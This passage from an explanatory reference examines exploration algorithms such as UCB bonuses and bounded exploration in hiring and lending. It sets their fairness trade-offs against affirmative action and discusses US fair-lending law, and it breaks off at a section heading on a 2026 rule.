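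The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could check the assumption by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. The applicants strict recruiters chose were no more likely to be hired than those lenient recruiters chose. This suggests that the recruiters weren't using hidden information to pick better applicants.

A second comparison avoided reweighting by including only the 2,275 people the company interviewed in the later period. Li and colleagues ranked them by UCB score and by a model of the recruiters' own preferences, then took the top half of each list. Of the people only on the UCB list, 17% were successful hires, against 6% of those only on the recruiters' list. This is direct evidence that the algorithm could rank interviewees better than the recruiters did, but the comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected.

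The third comparison used borderline applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. The table groups them by whether each algorithm gave them a high or low score.

| Borderline applicants | Led to a hire | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| High UCB score | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Low UCB score | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| High supervised-learning score | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Low supervised-learning score | 5.6% | 13.9% |

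Li and colleagues conclude that following the UCB scores in borderline cases would raise both the hiring rate and the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The differences between high and low UCB scorers are in that direction, but if the two groups' estimates are independent, each difference has a standard error of about three points and could easily be due to chance. The table's only clear result is that following the supervised-learning scores would reduce the Black and Hispanic share.

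The claim that the algorithms nearly tripled the hiring rate rests mainly on reweighting. The size of the diversity gain also depends on what the model predicts. When Li and colleagues trained the algorithms to predict job offers, whether or not the applicant accepted, the Black and Hispanic share was about 15% under UCB and less than 2% under supervised learning.

Exploration also risks much less in hiring than in lending. A failed interview takes up a few hours of staff time, and nine out of ten interviews at this company failed anyway. A default can cost a lender most of the loan. But repayment is a more objective outcome than a hire, which depends on the interviewers' judgment. If interviewers are biased against a group, exploration will lead the algorithm to predict that the group's members are unlikely to be hired, however good they would be at the job.

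### Hiding race and gender

The main UCB model used race, ethnicity and gender both to predict hiring and to calculate bonuses. Li and colleagues ran it again without those three variables.

| Share of interviews | UCB with race and gender | UCB without them |
|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 24% | 14% |
| Asian | 43% | 63% |
| White | 33% | 23% |

When the model could not see race, ethnicity and gender, about two-thirds of the increase in the Black and Hispanic share over the recruiters' 10% disappeared. The share was still higher than the recruiters', and close to the group's 13% share of applications.

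Asian applicants gained when the model had no data on race, because the bonus is smaller for applicants with common features. They made up 58% of applicants, so including race reduced their bonus. Without it, their less common educational and work backgrounds made them more unusual by the model's measure. The first model also gave less weight to attending a top university for Asian applicants than for others, which the second model couldn't do without data on race.

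The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that hiding the information made predictions less accurate but moved exploration towards Asian applicants, who had relatively high hiring rates. Some remaining features, such as having studied in India or China, were also related to ethnicity, so the model still had some information about it.

### Adding a quota

Li and colleagues also tested a more familiar solution, a quota. They kept the supervised-learning model but required the people it chose in each batch of 100 to match the racial and ethnic mix of the applicants. With the quota, the model's estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'.

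The researchers attribute this result to timing. The company interviewed only about six people per batch, so the quota meant choosing about one Black or Hispanic applicant each time. The model had to choose one even if none were strong candidates, and it couldn't choose three when three were strong. UCB chose more Black and Hispanic applicants on average, but the number varied from batch to batch.

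This can't explain the whole fall. Without a quota, the model selected a mix fairly close to the applicant pool, with about 40% white and 4% Black or Hispanic interviewees. Matching the pool would mean replacing about 11 in every 100 interviewees with people from other groups. Even if all 11 people who lost their places would have been hired and none of their replacements were, the hiring rate would fall only to about 21%. The quota must also have changed which people the model selected within each group, or the reweighted estimate must be very noisy. Li and colleagues don't separate these effects, so the result is poor evidence that quotas in general lower hiring rates. A quota applied over a whole year, for example, would let the company wait for strong candidates.

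### Did the algorithm learn anything?

The UCB algorithm chose a more diverse group from the start because of its exploration bonuses. Li and colleagues report no evidence that either algorithm learned from the interviews during the 16-month test. Supervised learning's estimated hiring rate seemed to drift down until it matched UCB's, but the difference was never statistically significant. The main results therefore show that exploring did the company little harm, but they don't show that the knowledge gained was useful.

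One reason is that the test replayed old applications. If UCB picked 50 theatre majors and the company had interviewed only five of them, the algorithm could learn from only those five. It would remain uncertain about theatre majors and keep giving them large bonuses. In real use, it would have seen all 50 results, and the bonuses would have shrunk quickly. The Black and Hispanic share under UCB didn't trend downward, but this may be partly because the replay kept the bonuses too high.

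The bonuses shrink as data accumulates, so Li and colleagues say the resulting gains in diversity would not last if minority applicants turned out to be weaker.

To test how the algorithms learn, the researchers simulated a steady improvement in Black applicants during 2018, until by the end of the year every one would have been hired. UCB detected the change sooner than supervised learning, which picked so few Black applicants that it had little chance to detect it. When white or Asian applicants improved instead, supervised learning detected the change much faster than it had for Black applicants, because it was already choosing many of them. When the simulation made Black or Hispanic applicants weaker, UCB sharply reduced the number it chose but still picked a few to keep learning.

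These results fit the theory that exploration is most useful for groups a firm rarely selects. But a group whose success rate climbs to 100% within a year is an extreme case. In lending, the usual hope is that a group has always been a somewhat better risk than the lender thought, which would be harder to detect.

### Exploring only a little below the cut-off

Tests closer to lending have used smaller or more artificial data. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, limit how far below the cut-off a lender explores:

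1. The lender estimates how scores are distributed among people who would repay and among people who would default, and uses the estimates to set a cut-off.
2. It sets a lower limit for exploration.
3. It approves everyone above the cut-off and a random share of the people between the limit and the cut-off.
4. It updates its estimates with the results, using only the same random share of the loans above the cut-off so that high scorers don't dominate.

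The limit comes from the equation

*F*(limit) = 2*F*(*m*) − *F*(cut-off),

where *F* is the estimated share of would-be defaulters who score below a given point, and *m* is a reference score that the lender keeps correcting. Suppose 90% of would-be defaulters score below the cut-off and *m* is their 60th percentile. The limit is then at the 30th percentile. If the estimates are right, half of the defaulters between the limit and the cut-off will score below *m*. If more than half score above it, the lender raises its estimate. Choosing the 70th percentile for *m* would raise the limit to the 50th, so the lender would take fewer risks but learn more slowly.

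The rule gives everyone between the limit and the cut-off the same chance of a loan, without measuring uncertainty about individual applicants. But the lender can explore less often as its estimates improve.

Yang and colleagues tested the rule on Adult, a standard dataset of people's incomes and characteristics. Earning more than $50,000 a year stood in for repaying a loan. They used 2.5% of the data to produce a biased starting estimate and let the remaining people arrive over time. The test combined exploration with a fairness constraint that required equal false-negative rates for white and non-white people.

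The estimates moved towards the true values for white people and for lower-earning non-white people. For non-white people earning more than $50,000, who correspond to creditworthy minority applicants in lending, the estimate improved at first but never became accurate. The dataset contained only 1,080 of them, and the rule did correct the estimate when the researchers added artificial people with the same characteristics. Exploration may take longest to work for the group it is most meant to help, because few of its members apply.

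In a second test, on FICO credit scores, the method corrected the estimates for both groups. Yang and colleagues measured how accurate the estimates became in these tests, but not whether approval gaps narrowed or the lender made money. In their experiments with artificial data, exploring further below the cut-off led to fewer mistakes in total, but more of them involved applicants far below the cut-off, and those mistakes are likely to be the most expensive.

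They also found that a fairness constraint can slow learning. If the constraint lowers a group's cut-off, the band below it narrows, and the lender collects less of the data the rule needs to correct its estimates for that group.

### Limiting the number of bad loans

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, base exploration more directly on uncertainty. Their method groups applicants by type, and a model decides on the types whose outcomes the lender has seen often enough. For types it has rarely seen, the lender approves a limited number of applicants at random, and it can favour those with higher model scores. Once the lender has enough results for a type, the model takes over.

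The number of exploratory loans depends on the largest share of bad loans that the lender will accept:

exploratory loans = ordinary loans × (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *a*),

where *a* is the limit for all loans and *b* is the limit for ordinary ones. If *a* is 15%, *b* is 10% and the lender makes 1,000 ordinary loans, it can make 58 exploratory ones. Even if all 58 borrowers default, along with 100 of the ordinary ones, bad loans are still just under 15% of the total. A lender can therefore put a limit on its losses before it learns anything about the new applicants.

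Keswani and colleagues also offer two optional fairness rules. One gives each group a share of the exploratory loans that roughly matches its share of the rarely seen applicants, so group membership, as well as uncertainty, affects who gets these loans. The other requires the model to approve similar proportions of each group.

A test of the method used a newer version of Adult with about 251,000 Californians, of whom 93% were white and 7% Black. A correct approval earned 200 and a mistaken one lost 500, so an approval broke even if it had a 71% chance of being correct. The test ran for 40 rounds, with a 15% limit on bad loans. The limit for ordinary loans rose to 15% by round 32, which left no room for exploration after that.

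Another test used German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers, to compare men and women. To get enough applicants, it drew 500 people from these records in each round, so the same people appeared repeatedly. The dataset also leaves out applicants whom the original lenders refused.

The table shows the average profit per round in thousands and the false-negative-rate difference in percentage points.

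| Rule | Adult: profit | Adult: difference | German: profit | German: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, no fairness rule | 71.5 | 8 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Exploration, both fairness rules | 74.1 | 6 | 8.8 | 6 |
| Fairness rule, no exploration | 71.1 | 11 | 8.7 | 6 |
| Kilbertus and colleagues' policy | 44.9 | 9 | 9.7 | 9 |
| Yang and colleagues' rule | −14.7 | 12 | −1.7 | 6 |
| Model trained on everyone's outcomes | 75.7 | 12 | 9.7 | 15 |

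On the Adult dataset, exploration without a fairness rule made about as much profit as a fairness rule without exploration, and the difference between the groups was three points smaller. Combining the two did slightly better on both measures. All versions of the method came close to the profit of a model trained on everyone's outcomes, data no real lender could have.

On the German Credit dataset, exploration alone made less profit than the fairness rule alone and left a larger difference between men and women. Results varied so much between runs that most of the differences between methods could be due to chance. The dataset has only 1,000 people, so there may also have been little left for exploration to discover.

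The table doesn't include an ordinary model with neither exploration nor a fairness rule, which is what most lenders would start from, so the results can't show how much exploration improves on current practice. Keswani and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, so the other exploring rules' poor results may partly be due to the settings they chose. They blame those methods' low profits on too many bad approvals. But on the Adult dataset, Kilbertus and colleagues' policy had a lower average share of bad approvals than the new method, 12% against 15%. Its low profit may instead have come from losses in a few early rounds or from approving too few people.

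### Fairness when loans change credit scores

In all the tests described so far, the lender's decisions did not change the applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) simulates a lender whose decisions affect people's credit scores. The initial applicants come from real FICO data, and scores run from 1 to 10. A borrower's score rises by one after a repayment and falls by one after a default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. A repaid loan earns the lender 0.2 and a default costs it 0.8, so it breaks even at an 80% repayment rate.

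The researchers wanted to keep the false-negative-rate difference below five points. A lender that measures it on approved loans will always find zero, because every good borrower in that data got a loan. Existing fairness methods that used this measure therefore had nothing to correct.

The new method fills in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions. These can be wrong too, and the error matters more for a group that the lender often refuses. If the lender refuses 60% of a group and overestimates their repayment rate by 10 points, its estimate for the whole group will be six points too high. The method therefore gives the lender a reason to explore. It adds a penalty when the people the lender refuses differ too much from those it has approved before:

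penalty for a group = refusal rate × average of *w*²,

where *w* compares how common a type of applicant is among the group's refusals and among its past approvals. (The version for false-negative rates also divides by the group's estimated repayment rate.) A type that makes up 30% of refusals but only 3% of past approvals has a *w* of 10. The lender can reduce the penalty by approving more people of that type. This is a form of group-level uncertainty, because the second model's predictions are least reliable for types that the lender has rarely approved.

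The table shows the lender's gain on a starting balance of 1,000.

| Rule | False-negative-rate difference | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit only | 38 points | 625 |
| Existing fairness method, using approved loans | 37 points | 627 |
| Same method, given everyone's outcomes | 5 points | 157 |
| New method | 3 points | 246 |
| New method, with firm refusals for the weakest applicants | 5 points | 326 |

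The new method almost eliminated the difference between groups without access to the refused applicants' outcomes, and it earned more than the method that had access to them. But it earned about 60% less than the lender that maximised profit. A version that refused anyone it gave less than a 25% chance of approval still earned about half as much as that lender.

These losses come from a rule that combines exploration with a strict fairness constraint, so they don't show how much a lender would lose from exploration alone. Valdrighi and colleagues varied the exploration penalty in a separate experiment, where fairness meant making equally accurate decisions about both groups. A moderate penalty gave the smallest difference in accuracy between the groups. With the largest penalty they tried, the lender approved too many people and the difference was greater than with no penalty.

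### Evidence from working lenders

None of these studies tested an exploration rule on a lender's live decisions. Li and colleagues looked through several industry surveys and found no reports of firms using bandit algorithms in hiring either.

Some lenders have approved applicants at random, including the one that supplied Kozodoi and colleagues' data. A South African lender gave loans to a random selection of applicants it would normally have narrowly rejected. Random approvals avoid the missing-outcome problem because the lender knows each applicant's chance of approval and doesn't have to estimate it. A lender with such data could also check whether the applicants an exploration rule would have chosen were the ones the lender learned most from.

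## How does this differ from affirmative action?

Some lenders have approved applicants at random to get better data. If a lender also explores to narrow gaps between groups, critics may suspect it of affirmative action, meaning a policy that favours people because they belong to a particular group. Lee and colleagues say that giving more loans where predictions are uncertain is "meaningfully different from affirmative action". Whether they are right depends mostly on whether the lender's model includes group membership.

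The meaning of "affirmative action" is contested. In the early 1970s the US government made its contractors set "goals" and "timetables" for hiring, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* describes a dispute over whether these were really quotas that required racial or gender preferences. Some philosophers thought they weren't, and understood affirmative action more broadly, as something that need not involve preferences. Exploration could count as affirmative action in that sense. Lee and colleagues deny only that exploration favours minority groups as such.

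### Bonuses, quotas and lower thresholds

Suppose a lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. It has made 100 loans to members of a minority group, and 78 of the borrowers repaid. With an ordinary cut-off it would refuse the group's next applicant. It could approve her instead by

- adding an uncertainty bonus, the 8-point half-width of the confidence interval, which lifts her to 86%
- reserving a quota of, say, 15% of its loans for the group
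- adding a fixed bonus of 5 points for everyone in the group, which lifts her to 83%
- lowering the group's threshold from 80% to 75%.

The fixed bonus and the lower threshold produce the same approvals, because an estimate plus 5 points exceeds 80% whenever the estimate exceeds 75%, so the table shows them together.

| | Uncertainty bonus | Quota | Fixed group bonus or lower group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
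| What triggers the advantage? | Few records of similar borrowers | Group membership | Group membership |
| What happens as data accumulate? | It shrinks towards zero | It stays the same | It stays the same |
| What if the loans go badly? | It ends when the whole interval is below 80% | It continues | It ends for applicants whose estimates fall below 75% |
| What if the uncertain group is well off? | The group benefits anyway | The group benefits only if the policy names it | The group benefits only if the policy names it |

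A lender using a fixed bonus does stop lending to a group after enough bad results. If the group's true repayment rate is 70%, its estimated rate drops below 75% after about 60 more loans, and the lender stops. With the uncertainty bonus, it would stop after about 100. The policies differ most when a group repays slightly too rarely to be profitable. At a true rate of 78%, the uncertainty bonus eventually becomes too small to justify lending, as it did for the cash-paid borrowers earlier. The fixed bonus stays large enough that the lender keeps lending and, on the same loan terms, keeps losing 2.5 cents on each dollar it lends this way. With a quota, the lender has to keep lending even at a 70% repayment rate, which costs it 12.5 cents per dollar. Li and colleagues draw the same contrast in hiring, where a quota sets a minimum regardless of how well the people selected perform.

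### Three test cases

A surgeon who moves to Chicago from Mumbai earns a high salary but has no American credit file, so the lender estimates a 77% chance that she will repay, give or take 9 points. The uncertainty bonus gets her a loan, which neither a lower threshold for Black applicants nor a quota for people from poor neighbourhoods would do. If the lender's exploration budget is small, she may get a loan that would otherwise have gone to someone much poorer. This makes sense for a policy meant to find out who repays, though it would be strange for one meant to help the disadvantaged.

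In the poor district from an earlier example, by contrast, 74% of 5,000 borrowers repaid, and the lender is so sure of that rate that an uncertainty bonus would not help the next applicant. A special approval threshold of 70% for the district would get him a loan, at an expected loss of 7.5 cents per dollar. If the district's low repayment rate results from past injustice, many supporters of affirmative action would say that it exists for cases like his.

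Lee and colleagues' distinction fits both of these cases, but it doesn't fit a third. Two people apply with the same job, income and debts, but one belongs to group A and the other to group B. The lender has made 2,500 loans to people from group A with these finances and 100 to people from group B, and 78% of each group repaid. If its model estimates the groups separately, the upper bound is 79.6% for the applicant from group A and 86.1% for the applicant from group B. Only the applicant from group B gets a loan, even though the two differ only in their group. If the lender leaves group out of the model, it has the same 2,600 records for both applicants. The upper bound is then 79.6% for each, and the lender refuses them both.

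Lee and colleagues' example leaves it unclear whether exploration differs from affirmative action. They imagine Applicant A, from a privileged group, whose estimate is slightly higher than that of Applicant B, from an under-privileged group, though the two ranges overlap. The lender's chance of choosing B is proportional to the probability that B is the better risk. If A's estimate is 82%, give or take 2 points, and B's is 78%, give or take 8, that probability is about 17%. The calculation would be the same if B were the privileged applicant. A lender that used it only for under-privileged applicants would be practising affirmative action, and Lee and colleagues don't say what happens when the privileged applicant's estimate is the less certain one.

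### Is the bonus a group preference under another name?

The case for thinking so goes like this:

1. A policy is a group preference if it gives people an advantage because of their group, whatever the lender calls it.
2. If the model includes group membership, some applicants get loans that people with the same finances but a different group don't get.
3. If the model leaves group membership out, the lender can still foresee which groups will gain, and may adopt the policy for that reason.
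4. Either way, people gain because of their group, so the policy is a group preference.

In Li and colleagues' hiring test, Asian applicants got smaller bonuses because being Asian was so common in the data. A defender of the group-aware version could argue that the bonus therefore rewards rarity rather than race, since a preference for minorities would be unlikely to work that way. But an applicant whose bonus is smaller because she is Asian has still been treated differently because of her race, even if the formula would have treated any other common trait the same way.

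The defender could add that the advantage is temporary. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, study a job market in which all groups are equally skilled but employers have to learn how to interpret each group's qualifications, such as recommendation letters that may follow different conventions in different cultures. As in lending, an unlucky start can permanently exclude a minority group. When one group is smaller than the other, the expected loss from such mistakes keeps growing in proportion to the number of hires.

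Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy that makes employers follow the upper confidence bound. The subsidy shrinks as data accumulate, so its total cost grows only with about the square root of the number of hires. A "hybrid" version ends the subsidy once employers have enough data to keep learning without it, which keeps the total cost almost constant regardless of the number of hires. The subsidy is close to a pure group-aware uncertainty bonus, and Komiyama and Noda describe it as temporary affirmative action.

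That name seems right, because a preference with an end date is still a preference. The objection therefore succeeds against the group-aware version. Supporters of that version have to concede the preference, but they can still argue that it is justified because it is short, responds to evidence and corrects a mistake that also hurts employers.

The objection to the group-blind version is weaker because it depends on the lender's motive. American lawyers are debating the same issue in school admissions. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-based university admissions, and some schools have turned to criteria that don't mention race but are likely to produce a diverse intake. Forde-Mazrui (2024) uses the term "ends-colorblindness" for the view that a race-related aim makes a policy suspect even if its methods are neutral. On this view, a school that favoured poor applicants in order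 to admit more minority students would face the same scrutiny as one that used race directly. Starr (2024), in *The Magnet School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness*, argues against extending colorblindness this far, partly because it would call many existing policies into question.

According to *Race-Neutrality, Baselines, and Ideological Jujitsu After Students for Fair Admissions*, neither side of the affirmative action debate has been consistent about neutral-looking criteria. Opponents of affirmative action now object to these criteria using arguments their adversaries used to make, while defenders of diversity now say the criteria are neutral, as the George W. Bush administration used to.

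Whether exploration is a group preference depends on whether the lender would do it regardless of who benefits, not on whether the lender can foresee who will. A lender with an ordinary cut-off can foresee that it will mostly turn away groups with short credit histories, so if foresight were enough, ordinary credit scoring would be a preference for everyone else. If lending to poorly documented applicants pays for itself through what the lender learns, the lender has a reason to do it whether those applicants are mostly Black, mostly rural or mostly well-paid immigrants.

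The motive is harder to defend when the lender explores more than profit can justify. Suppose a bonus of 4 points would earn the most in the long run, but the lender chooses 8 because that brings minority approvals closer to everyone else's. The same formula applies to every applicant, but the lender added the extra 4 points to help a group. Whether that makes them a group preference depends on whether one judges a policy by its purpose or only by how it works, which the mathematics of exploration can't settle.

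In the hiring test, leaving group membership out of the model removed about two-thirds of the increase in Black and Hispanic interviewees. It can also hide the mistake that exploration is supposed to find. If the applicants from group B in the example above actually repay 85% of the time, a lender with a group-blind model refuses them along with everyone else who has the same finances, and sees no reason to look further.

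### Favouring the worse applicant

A rejected applicant may care less about groups than about losing out to someone who is a worse risk. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, turn this complaint into a mathematical standard. A lender's rule is fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every pair of applicants in every round:

(chance of choosing *j*) > (chance of choosing *k*) only if (true quality of *j*) > (true quality of *k*).

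Quality means expected profit, which depends only on the probability of repayment if the loans are on the same terms. The δ allows for a small chance that the data are misleading. The standard doesn't require equal approval rates, so a group that repays less often can get fewer loans. But a lender must never favour a worse applicant over a better one, and must give equally good applicants the same chance, even while it is still learning how good each applicant is.

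UCB can break this rule. Suppose salaried applicants repay 78% of the time and cash-paid applicants only 70%, but by luck 78 of the first 100 cash-paid borrowers repaid. UCB then approves the next cash-paid applicant and refuses the next salaried one, who is more likely to repay.

An ordinary cut-off can also violate this standard, because the standard concerns applicants' true quality and the lender has only estimates. The lender in the first example wasn't exploring, yet it approved group A and refused group B, whose members were just as likely to repay. Someone who objects to UCB on these grounds should also object to conventional credit scoring.

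Joseph and colleagues' own solution, FairBandits, requires the lender to choose two types of applicant with equal probability as long as their confidence intervals overlap. These overlaps can form chains. Suppose three types have intervals of 70–78%, 76–84% and 82–90%. The lender can be confident that the top type is a better risk than the bottom type, but it must still give all three the same chance because the middle type might be as good as either of the others. Once a gap opens between a type and the chain that contains the highest upper bound, the lender permanently stops choosing that type.

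This is fair in the required sense, but very slow. With *k* types of applicant, UCB starts to do well after a number of decisions proportional to *k*, while FairBandits needs a number proportional to *k*³. For 50 types, leaving out the constants, that is 50 decisions against 125,000. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair rule can improve on *k*³ in the worst case:

1. They imagine types whose repayment rates are only about 1/(3*k*) apart, with at least a one in four chance that any two neighbours are exactly equal.
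2. Telling such close neighbours apart takes about *k*² results for each type.
3. Until it can tell them apart, a fair lender must spread its decisions evenly over all *k* types, so it needs about *k* × *k*² decisions.

This problem can get worse when the lender predicts from many features. If repayment depends on a weighted sum of them, a fair lender can learn in a reasonable time. But if people are likely to repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past default, the time a fair lender needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. If the lender must never favor a worse applicant over a better one, many good applicants can therefore miss out on loans for a very long time.

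In this model the lender picks one applicant per round, so approving one person always means refusing another. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to a firm that can choose several people, or everyone who qualifies. The firm still may not favor one applicant over another unless the algorithm is certain that the first is better.

A lender that isn't short of money can also reply that its exploratory loans are in addition to its ordinary ones, so the salaried applicant would have been refused anyway and has lost nothing. This reply fails if the lender has a fixed budget, as in Lee and colleagues' simulation. Even without a fixed budget, an applicant with a firm estimate of 79% could fairly ask why he was refused when someone with a shaky 75% was approved. The reason is that the lender would learn more from the other loan. That concerns future profits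 and future applicants, not which of the two deserves the money more. Lenders have no quick way to find out who merits a loan, but people who think loans should go strictly by merit will still object.

### Is it fair to draw lots?

Some versions of exploration choose applicants at random, which raises a different complaint. If 400 people are eligible and the lender draws 40 of them, it turns down 360 whose applications may be just as good. Lee and colleagues point out that this conflicts with a common idea of individual fairness, that similar people should be treated similarly. They also cite research suggesting that whether people accept a random procedure depends partly on how familiar it is. Few people expect a bank to use a lottery, though many accept one for places at a popular school.

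One reply is that everyone in the draw had the same chance. The ordinary cut-off also treats these 400 people alike, but it refuses them all, which doesn't seem to help anyone. Joseph and colleagues' merit standard often requires a lottery, because applicants the lender can't yet tell apart must have equal chances. The complaint is much stronger if the lender randomly refuses people it expects to repay, but the semi-logistic policy avoids this.

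Removing the randomness doesn't guarantee consistency either. Under the upper-bound rule, the lender approves a cash-paid applicant when it has 1,600 loans on record and refuses an identical applicant 100 loans later. Any lender that learns from experience will sometimes treat similar people differently because they applied at different times.

Rastogi and Joachims go further and use a lottery as their standard of fairness. They imagine 12,000 students applying for 500 college places. The college's model separates strong from weak applicants well in the majority group, giving 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them a 10% chance. About 200 of them are qualified, but if admissions staff read the applications in order of probability, they fill the class before they reach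 any minority applicants.

A lottery among all qualified students would admit the same share of qualified students from each group. Rastogi and Joachims therefore rank applications so that, wherever staff stop reading, they will have covered about the same share of each group's expected number of qualified students. This differs from a quota based on group size, and nobody has to decide in advance which group is disadvantaged. But the ranking depends on group membership, so it is open to the same objection as a group-aware bonus.

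To find 500 qualified students this way, the staff would also have to read about 1,300 applications, 840 of them from the minority group, instead of the 556 they would read in order of probability. The extra reading may be acceptable in admissions, where staff find out who is qualified before they offer anyone a place. But a lender finds out who will repay only by making the loans. If it made 840 loans to people with a 10% chance of repaying, about 756 of them would default.

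### Affirmative information

Lenders can also learn more about people without lending more. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) compares affirmative action with "affirmative information", which means collecting more data about applicants from groups that repay less often on average.

The paper starts from an awkward fact. Even if a lender ignores group membership and its scores are as accurate as the data allow, creditworthy people from the group with the lower average are more likely to be refused. Reich explains this with a simple model in which each applicant has a true ability to repay, *a*, and repays if it is above zero. The expected score of someone in a group with average ability μ is

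(1 − γ)μ + γ*a*,

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the data capture. The less the lender knows, the more the score depends on the group's average. Suppose γ is 0.5, one group averages 0 and the other averages −1. An applicant with a true ability of 1 can expect a score of 0.5 if she comes from the first group and 0 if she comes from the second. The lender doesn't need to know her group for this to happen, because her income, debts and assets already reflect it. If better data raise γ to 0.8 for the second group, her expected score there rises to 0.6.

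Reich then proves what it takes to remove the gap in mistaken refusals. If groups differ in how often they repay and predictions are imperfect, the false-negative rate of the lower-repaying group can match or beat the other group's only if at least one of these is true:

- The group is over-represented among approvals, meaning that its share of approved applicants is larger than its share of all the people who would repay.
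- The lender's decisions are more accurate for that group. Its approved applicants repay at least as often as the other group's, and a larger share of its refused applicants would have defaulted.

The reason is mostly arithmetic. For each group,

share of would-be repayers approved = (repayment rate among those approved) × (approval rate) / (repayment rate of the whole group).

If the group isn't over-represented, its approval rate divided by its repayment rate is no higher than the other group's. The repayment rate among its approved applicants then has to compensate for any difference. Closing the gap in mistaken approvals as well is harder, and Reich shows that it always requires over-representation.

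This limits what exploration can achieve. Exploration gives a lender more outcomes to learn from, but Reich's lender already has the best possible model for its data, so more loans of the same kind wouldn't improve its predictions. An uncertainty bonus may over-represent a group for a while, but once the bonus fades, the lender will still refuse more of the good applicants from a group that repays less often, unless it also learns new facts about each applicant, which affirmative information provides.

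To compare affirmative information with affirmative action, Reich used a large US Census Bureau survey. As a proxy for loan repayment, Reich used whether people reported being able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills in 2016. About 93% of those who had studied beyond high school could pay, compared with 89% of the rest. A basic model predicted ability to pay from people's assets, debts and monthly income two years earlier. At every cut-off, it approved a smaller share of creditworthy people in the less-educated group than in the more-educated group.

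For affirmative action, Reich lowered the less-educated group's cut-off until the shares were equal. For affirmative information, Reich kept the same cut-off for everybody but gave that group new scores based on many more survey answers about household finances, food security, family structure and use of social programmes. Accuracy improved modestly, with the average squared error falling from 0.098 to 0.092.

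At first, affirmative action did more for creditworthy people in the less-educated group, although a smaller share of the loans were repaid. The order changed when Reich let the lender choose new cut-offs to maximise

(good loans) − *k* × (defaults),

where *k* is the number of good loans needed to cover one default. Under affirmative action, the lender became stricter overall. The less-educated group gained a little, the other group lost, and once *k* reached about 45 the lender could no longer make a profit and stopped lending. Under affirmative information, the more-educated group's chances hardly changed, and the less-educated group did better than under affirmative action at all but the lowest values of *k*.

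Those low values are the relevant ones for many lenders. With a *k* of 45, a loan needs a 98% chance of repayment to break even. The lenders in this reference's examples have a *k* of 4 and a threshold of 80%, which is well below the average repayment rate of either group in the survey. Reich warns that affirmative information may work less well in such cases. When most people already qualify, more precise scores can push some of them below the cut-off, including some who would have repaid.

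Collecting the data also costs money, which the comparison leaves out. Affirmative information isn't neutral between groups either. In Reich's test, only the less-educated applicants got the detailed scores, so in practice only they would have had to tell the lender whether they had enough to eat. A lender could avoid this by asking everyone the same questions, but then its predictions would improve for both groups, and the gap between them might not close.

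## May a lender legally do this?

An American bank may not give an applicant a larger uncertainty bonus because of her race or sex. It is probably allowed to approve applicants whose repayment is hard to predict under a rule that ignores race and sex. No court appears to have ruled on such a rule, so how the law applies to exploration must mostly be inferred. The bank's motive also affects whether the rule is legal.

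### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, even without hostility. A lender also breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral-looking criterion, such as a postcode, as a stand-in for race. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy harms one group disproportionately without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended the harm.

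Until July 2026, the official commentary on the federal lending regulation set out a test for disparate impact that works like this:

1. A practice that looks neutral has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The lender can defend the practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need.
3. The defence fails if a less disparate practice would meet the need about as well.

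In the earlier example, a lender approved 80% of group A's applicants and 44% of group B's. If applicants from group B challenged that gap, the lender could reply that its cut-off predicts default. The applicants could then argue that a rule with some exploration would earn the lender as much and refuse fewer people from group B. The simulations give this argument some support, but the lender could fairly answer that nobody has tested such a rule on live lending decisions.

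A bonus that uses race or sex is disparate treatment, even if the same formula would have favoured any other rare group. If the bonus ignores both, it treats people with identical finances alike, but it could still have a disparate impact. Applicants from the well-documented poor district in the earlier example get almost no bonus. If most of them are Black, they could complain that the extra loans go to other people. The ordinary cut-off would have refused them too, but their complaint is stronger if the lender has a fixed budget and its exploratory loans replace ordinary ones.

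A random draw isn't disparate treatment if neither the pool nor the odds of selection depend on a protected characteristic, but the result can still look discriminatory. Suppose 100 of 400 eligible applicants are Black and the lender draws 40 people. On average it will pick 10 Black applicants, but about one draw in 28 will pick five or fewer. A sensible lender would keep the list of eligible applicants and the random numbers to prove that the applicants were picked at random and not by a loan officer.

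### What American lenders may consider

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 originally banned discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Act covers business loans as well as mortgages, credit cards and other consumer credit. The CFPB implements it through rules called Regulation B.

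Under Regulation B, age is the only protected characteristic that a statistically sound credit scoring system may use as a variable, and the system may not count old age against an applicant. An American lender therefore couldn't use the version of Li and colleagues' formula that includes race and gender, even if race affected only the size of the bonus.

If a lender has few borrowers over 62, an uncertainty bonus that includes age will favour older applicants, which the law allows. But if it has few borrowers under 25, an older applicant could lose out to a younger one with the same estimate. It is unclear whether that would count as holding the older applicant's age against her.

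Regulation B also stops lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, with some exceptions, mainly for mortgages. A car lender therefore can't easily check whether exploration has narrowed a racial gap. It could estimate race from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may use such estimates to check their own compliance, but it declined to add this to the regulation.

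### The 2026 rule

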